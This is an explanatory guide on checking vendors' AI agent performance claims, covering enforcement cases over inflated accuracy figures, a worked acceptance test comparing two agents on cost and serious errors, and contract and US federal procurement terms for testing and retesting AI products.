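### Legal action over accuracy claims

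US authorities have acted against several vendors over claims about how well their AI products work. The cases below centered on questions about evidence similar to those raised by agent benchmark claims, though none involved agent benchmarks.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Random guessing would score 50% on a test where half the texts came from AI. According to the complaint, the company had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while claiming to have also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. A buyer could have raised the same doubt without running a test, by asking which kinds of text the 98% covered.

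In August 2025, the FTC approved a final order that allows Workado to advertise its detector's effectiveness only if the claim isn't misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. Workado must also keep that evidence. A buyer can apply the same standard by asking any vendor for the evidence it had on the day the advertisement appeared. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), considers the standard unsettled but expects it to require information about a model's testing and training.

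In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies over its advertising for a product that summarizes patients' data for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious invented statements) of less than 1 per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the attorney general's investigation found the company's figures "likely inaccurate". The settlement was not financial. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and any misstatement of its error rate, so the case did not establish the true rate.

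A buyer could have questioned that figure with simple arithmetic. If the true error rate is $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of finding none in $n$ summaries is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 100,000, this chance has to fall below 5%, so

$$n>\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.00001)}\approx 300{,}000$$

The vendor would need to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours. A vendor claiming such a low error rate should be able to explain who did the checking, or what other method it used, and whether the rate is per summary or per statement.

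Business customers have some protection too. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concludes from a case about AI-related advertising services that the FTC will act when deceptive claims harm businesses, not just individual consumers. The FTC's August 2025 complaint against Air AI, which ended in a settlement, alleged, among other things, that the company had misrepresented the performance of what it sold to entrepreneurs and small businesses. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), says, however, that the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do, though it still pursues false statements about their capabilities.

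The advertising industry also has its own watchdog, the National Advertising Division. Its decisions don't have the force of law, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers can cite them. Holland & Knight lists the problems the division keeps finding in AI advertising, including features that are not yet available, demonstrations that the product can't consistently match, and claims of higher productivity based on users' impressions. A buyer can ask about all of these in the same letter as the benchmark score, and shouldn't rely on legal action instead, because it usually comes after customers have paid. The buyer should keep a dated copy of the advertisement and get the vendor's answers in writing, since both may matter in a contract or a complaint.

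### Grading the invented claim

The finance director can now grade each part of the advertisement separately:

| Part of the claim | What the evidence shows | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Our agent" | The vendor tested the premium plan but offered her the standard plan | Unsupported for her purchase |
| "scores 65%" | True of the best run; the average was 63% | Partly supported |
| "five points above" | Unequal time and tools, a margin of about 10 points, and no lead on undisputed tasks | Unsupported |
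| "its nearest rival" | The leaderboard lists only agents that someone entered | Unknown |
| Suitable for supplier reports (implied) | 7 of 15 purchasing tasks passed | Very weak support |

She can keep the agent on her shortlist, because nothing here shows that it is bad at the work. But she has no reason to pay more for it than for the rival.

The vendor could improve the evidence by running both the standard plan and the rival three times on each of the 88 undisputed tasks, with the same time limit and tools. The 528 trials would cost at most $3,168, at $6 each, plus the cost of grading. The comparison would then be fair and would cover the right product, although a lead of a few points could still be due to chance.

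## How a buyer can run its own test and write it into a contract

The agent on the finance director's shortlist passed seven of 15 purchasing tasks in a public benchmark. That is weak evidence of how it would handle her company's supplier reports. She can get better evidence from an acceptance test, a buyer's own test that a product must pass before or during a contract.

### Choosing past jobs

Suppose her staff write 200 supplier reports a year. 180 are ordinary and 20 are high-value, meaning a bad recommendation could stop production. A random sample of 40 would contain only about four high-value jobs, so she draws 30 ordinary jobs and 10 high-value ones, chosen at random within each group. When she averages the results, she gives the ordinary jobs 90% of the weight and the high-value jobs 10%, to match their shares of a normal year's reports.

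She draws the jobs from the purchasing log instead of asking colleagues for good examples. People tend to suggest jobs that went smoothly, while the log also contains vague requests and reports that a manager sent back.

For each job, she saves the request, the files that staff had at the time, the first draft and the accepted version. Whoever approved the report notes why they approved it and what had to change first, and she uses these notes to write the rubric. She needs the first draft because it would be unfair to compare an agent's first attempt with a report that people had already corrected twice. She also restricts the agent to the saved files, because with web access it might find out what happened later, for example that one of the suppliers went bankrupt.

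A vendor that runs the agent on its own computers will see the requests and files, but the buyer withholds the accepted reports, the rubric and the grades. Each vendor gets five other past jobs for setting up its agent and may not change anything once the test begins. The buyer saves the ten unused high-value jobs for a later retest.

### Grading blind and setting the pass mark

An assistant puts the agents' reports and the staff's first drafts into the same template, removes the names and shuffles them. The graders are purchasing staff who did not work on those jobs. The grading is blind because employees who fear for their jobs may mark an agent down, and a manager who proposed the purchase may be generous. Graders may still recognize an agent's style, so they also guess who wrote each report. If they are usually right, the grading was not really blind.

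For each report, the graders record a score, the minutes they spent checking it and fixing small mistakes, and any serious errors. The buyer defines a serious error in advance as one that would have led the company to the wrong supplier or price. An AI judge could supply the scores once the buyer has validated it, but the people who will do the checking must still record their own time.

She also writes down the pass mark before anyone sees a result, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards to prefer a favorite. To pass, an agent may make at most two serious errors in the 40 jobs and must cost less than half as much per report as her staff. If several agents pass, she will choose the cheapest. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement*, a short guide for US state governments, similarly advises buyers to set and weight their criteria before reading proposals.

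If the 40 jobs are treated as alike, an agent that makes a serious error in 4% of reports has a 79% chance of staying within the error limit, and one that does so in 13% of reports has a 9% chance. A stricter limit would reject more good agents. Even an agent with no serious errors in 40 jobs could have a true serious-error rate of about 7% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

### How the agent with the higher score loses

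Here are the invented results for two agents and the staff:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, 30 ordinary jobs | 90 | 84 | 86 |
| Average score, 10 high-value jobs | 70 | 74 | 76 |
| Weighted average score | 88 | 83 | 85 |
| Serious errors, ordinary jobs | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Serious errors, high-value jobs | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Vendor's fee per report | $6 | $10 | – |
| Writing the report | – | – | $300 |
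| Checking and small corrections | $40 | $55 | $25 |
| Correcting serious errors | $78 | $24 | $24 |
| Total cost per report | $124 | $89 | $349 |

Staff time costs $60 an hour. Staff take five hours to write a report and 40 minutes to check one of agent A's. Correcting a serious error takes ten hours, or $600, because someone has to redo the comparison and reopen talks with suppliers.

Agent A made serious errors in 3 of 30 ordinary jobs and 4 of 10 high-value ones. At those rates, it would make 18 serious errors in a year's 180 ordinary reports and 8 in the 20 high-value ones, or 26 in total. Correcting them would cost $15,600, or $78 per report. Agent B would make 8 serious errors a year, 6 in ordinary reports and 2 in high-value ones. Correcting those would cost $4,800, or $24 per report.

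Agent A costs $35 more per report than agent B, or $7,000 more a year, even though it has the higher average score and the lower fee, and its reports take less time to check. The score doesn't reflect the extra cost because a report may lose only a few points for a serious error. Agent A also exceeds the limit of two serious errors.

In general, the cost per report is

$$C=f+wt+ek$$

where $f$ is the fee, $w$ is the hourly cost of staff, $t$ is the hours they spend on each report, $e$ is the number of serious errors per report and $k$ is the cost of correcting one.

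The choice between the agents depends on that last figure. Excluding the cost of serious errors, agent A costs $46 per report and agent B costs $65. Agent A makes 13 serious errors per 100 reports and agent B makes four, so agent A would be cheaper only if correcting an error cost less than about $211. The $600 applies only if someone catches the error in time. An error that reaches the factory could cost far more, which is another reason to prefer agent B.

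The evidence against agent A is not conclusive. If the nine serious errors occurred in nine different jobs, two equally reliable agents would split them 7 to 2 or more unevenly about 18% of the time. A sensible next step is a paid pilot, which the Open Contracting Partnership also recommends. Agent B would handle real requests for a few months while staff checked every report and kept recording their time and any errors.

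### Contract terms that keep the result meaningful

The test result applies only to the product the company tested, so the contract should name the model version, subscription plan, settings and tools. The director can attach the settings file from the test. Vendors regularly replace their models, so the contract also has to cover what happens when the product changes.

The General Services Administration (GSA) has a standard clause for federal AI purchases that is a useful model for contract language. It took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause covers agents as well as chatbots when they handle government data, and that it overrides conflicting terms of service. A private buyer needs a similar provision that the signed contract overrides the vendor's online terms, which might otherwise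 allow changes that the contract forbids.

According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the clause gives agencies time to test a new model while the old one is still running, at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. But the contractor only has to make "reasonable efforts" to provide this access. If another company supplies the underlying model and decides to retire it, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available.

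The clause also requires the contractor to give notice within seven days after identifying a material change that worsens performance or weakens safeguards. That is too late to prevent harm, so a buyer should also ask for advance notice of planned changes. The finance director could require 30 days' access to both versions and the right to stay on the old one if the new one fails her test.

The testing software can also be discontinued. Zava points out that OpenAI scheduled its Evals service, which customers used to run tests, to shut down on November 30, the same day Anthropic planned to retire a version of Claude Sonnet. A buyer should keep its tasks, rubrics and grades in ordinary files that it can move to another tool.

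A right to retest should cover the live product with the buyer's own settings, since a vendor's demonstration may run on a different setup. GSA's clause gives agencies this right for automated tests. The contract must also define failure. The director allows at most two serious errors in 40 jobs, so a good agent with a 4% error rate would fail a single retest 21% of the time by bad luck. If she can end the contract only after two failed retests in a row, on different jobs, the risk of wrongly dropping this agent falls to about 5%. An agent with a 13% error rate would still fail both retests 82% of the time. She also needs the right to suspend the agent immediately after a dangerous error. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government can suspend use at any time.

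Failures are easier to investigate when the buyer has records. GSA's clause calls for a summary of the agent's recorded steps, the sources it retrieved and the model that handled each request. The buyer can use the model information to see whether the vendor has started sending some requests to a cheaper model. The contractor has to supply only what its system records, so Zava sensibly suggests requesting a summary during the pilot to see what is missing.

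The buyer should own the test jobs, the rubric, the grades and the staff's corrections. The corrections are especially valuable for training because they show how to turn a bad report into a good one. The White House budget office (OMB) memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), directs agencies to permanently ban vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on the agency's non-public inputs and outputs without explicit consent. A rubric or a grade may not count as an input or an output, so a private contract should name them separately. It should also require the vendor to delete its copies and any model weights fine-tuned on the buyer's data, and to confirm the deletion in writing.

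Finally, the buyer needs an affordable way out if performance falls. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends a short first term, renewal based on results and a termination clause with 60 to 90 days' notice. Leaving also brings decommissioning costs. When the government ends a contract because the contractor failed, GSA's clause caps the contractor's liability for these costs at 25% of the affected order. On a $40,000 order, the agency would pay any decommissioning costs above $10,000.

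### What US agencies are supposed to do, and what they do

M-25-22 applies many of the same ideas to federal purchases. Agencies must test proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. Their contracts must let them keep evaluating the product, for example every three or six months. The memo also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the previous version if it doesn't.

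The memo's rules on test data address overfitting, though the memo doesn't use that word. Overfitting means adapting a system so closely to known examples that it does worse on new ones. An agency that runs an independent evaluation must use data it has defined itself. The vendor should not have access to the data, which should be as similar as possible to what the system will handle in real use.

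For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration. Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after signing a contract. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of Commerce, said that well-defined, universal tests do not exist because AI services vary so much.

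The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. To meet its deadlines, it used an existing contract, which limited the AI terms it could add, and it could not require the vendor to test the product after the award. On another purchase, the agency noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. It told the vendor but kept no record of this, then extended its use of the vendor for another year. Other parts of the agency could easily have bought the same service without learning of the weakness.

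Two other purchases went better. Maven, a military program that finds potential targets in images, gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. GSA runs a set of tests on leading models for USAi, its shared AI platform for federal agencies, partly to decide whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices.

A comparison with existing methods can also show that a product isn't worth buying. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts in survey responses because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Staff did not document what they had learned, although the department had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. GAO recommended that all four agencies start collecting such lessons systematically, and they agreed.

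GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they don't show how common these problems are. The contracts it analyzed date from September 2018 to February 2025, before M-25-22 appeared, so they also can't show whether the memo has improved testing.

In March 2026, GSA and NIST announced an agreement meant to make testing easier. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for methods of testing AI within employees' real work on USAi, guidelines for testing before deployment, and tools for measuring performance afterwards. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) will do this work. GSA adds that the partners will produce checklists for other agencies and help them choose and interpret benchmarks. These are sensible aims, especially since officials at all five agencies told GAO that they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. But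 a common checklist can't specify what counts as a serious error for a disaster planner or a benefits office, so each agency will still need its own test cases.

### Whether vendors should test their own products

Even M-25-22 lets an agency leave the testing to the vendor "when most appropriate". In that case, the agency must monitor the testing closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

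A later memo, M-26-04 from December 2025, covers language models and aims to make government AI truthful and politically neutral. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for not repeating the earlier memo's requirement of independent evaluation. Vendors benefit from good results and can tune a product to popular benchmarks. Hickok also objects that agencies have to update existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most leading model providers already have contracts.

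The criticism is largely right, though the contrast between the memos is less sharp than Hickok suggests, because M-25-22 also permits vendor testing. A vendor's test can be useful if the buyer chooses the tasks, receives every result and repeats some of the trials, but a benchmark score that the vendor chose to supply meets none of these conditions.

GSA's clause, which came out about six months after Hickok's article, partly addresses the objection by letting the government run its own assessments. But that right does little good if the government doesn't use it, and contracting officers can decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts.

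### What a small buyer can afford

The finance director's test costs $7,840, slightly more than the $7,000 a year she saves by choosing agent B over agent A. Collecting the 40 jobs takes 30 hours, checking 120 reports (40 from each agent and 40 from the staff) takes 80, and having a second person regrade a quarter of the reports takes 10. At $60 an hour, those 120 hours cost $7,200, and the two vendors' fees add $640.

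A company that needs only 20 reports a year would save $700 by making the same choice, too little to justify a test of this size. It could instead try one agent on ten past jobs. With agent B, at the same rates, this would take about 17 hours and cost around $1,100. If the jobs reflect the company's usual mix, an agent with a 13% rate of serious errors has a 75% chance of making at least one across the ten jobs. But a test this small can't show that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised. Staff have to check the reports during a pilot anyway, so recording the minutes spent and the errors found adds useful evidence with little extra work.

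Sharing a test makes sense for buyers whose work is similar. Ten small manufacturers could each contribute ten past purchasing jobs to a trade association, which could build a 100-job test and spread the cost among them. The association would have to hide each member's prices from the others, and each member should still try a few of its own difficult cases.

US agencies already share some of this work through USAi, which saves them from building separate test systems. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026 and 16 more were due to join by the end of the year. The service has been free, but GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that GSA plans to charge agencies for it from the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October.

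An outside evaluator is worth paying for when the buyer's staff could not recognize a serious error. A small clinic, for example, may have nobody who can reliably check an agent's advice on drug interactions, and a missed error could injure a patient. An outsider is also useful when a large payment depends on the result, because the buyer has a reason to find faults and the vendor has a reason to deny them. The evaluator should still use the buyer's past cases, and the contract should name the evaluator and set the pass mark before the test begins.
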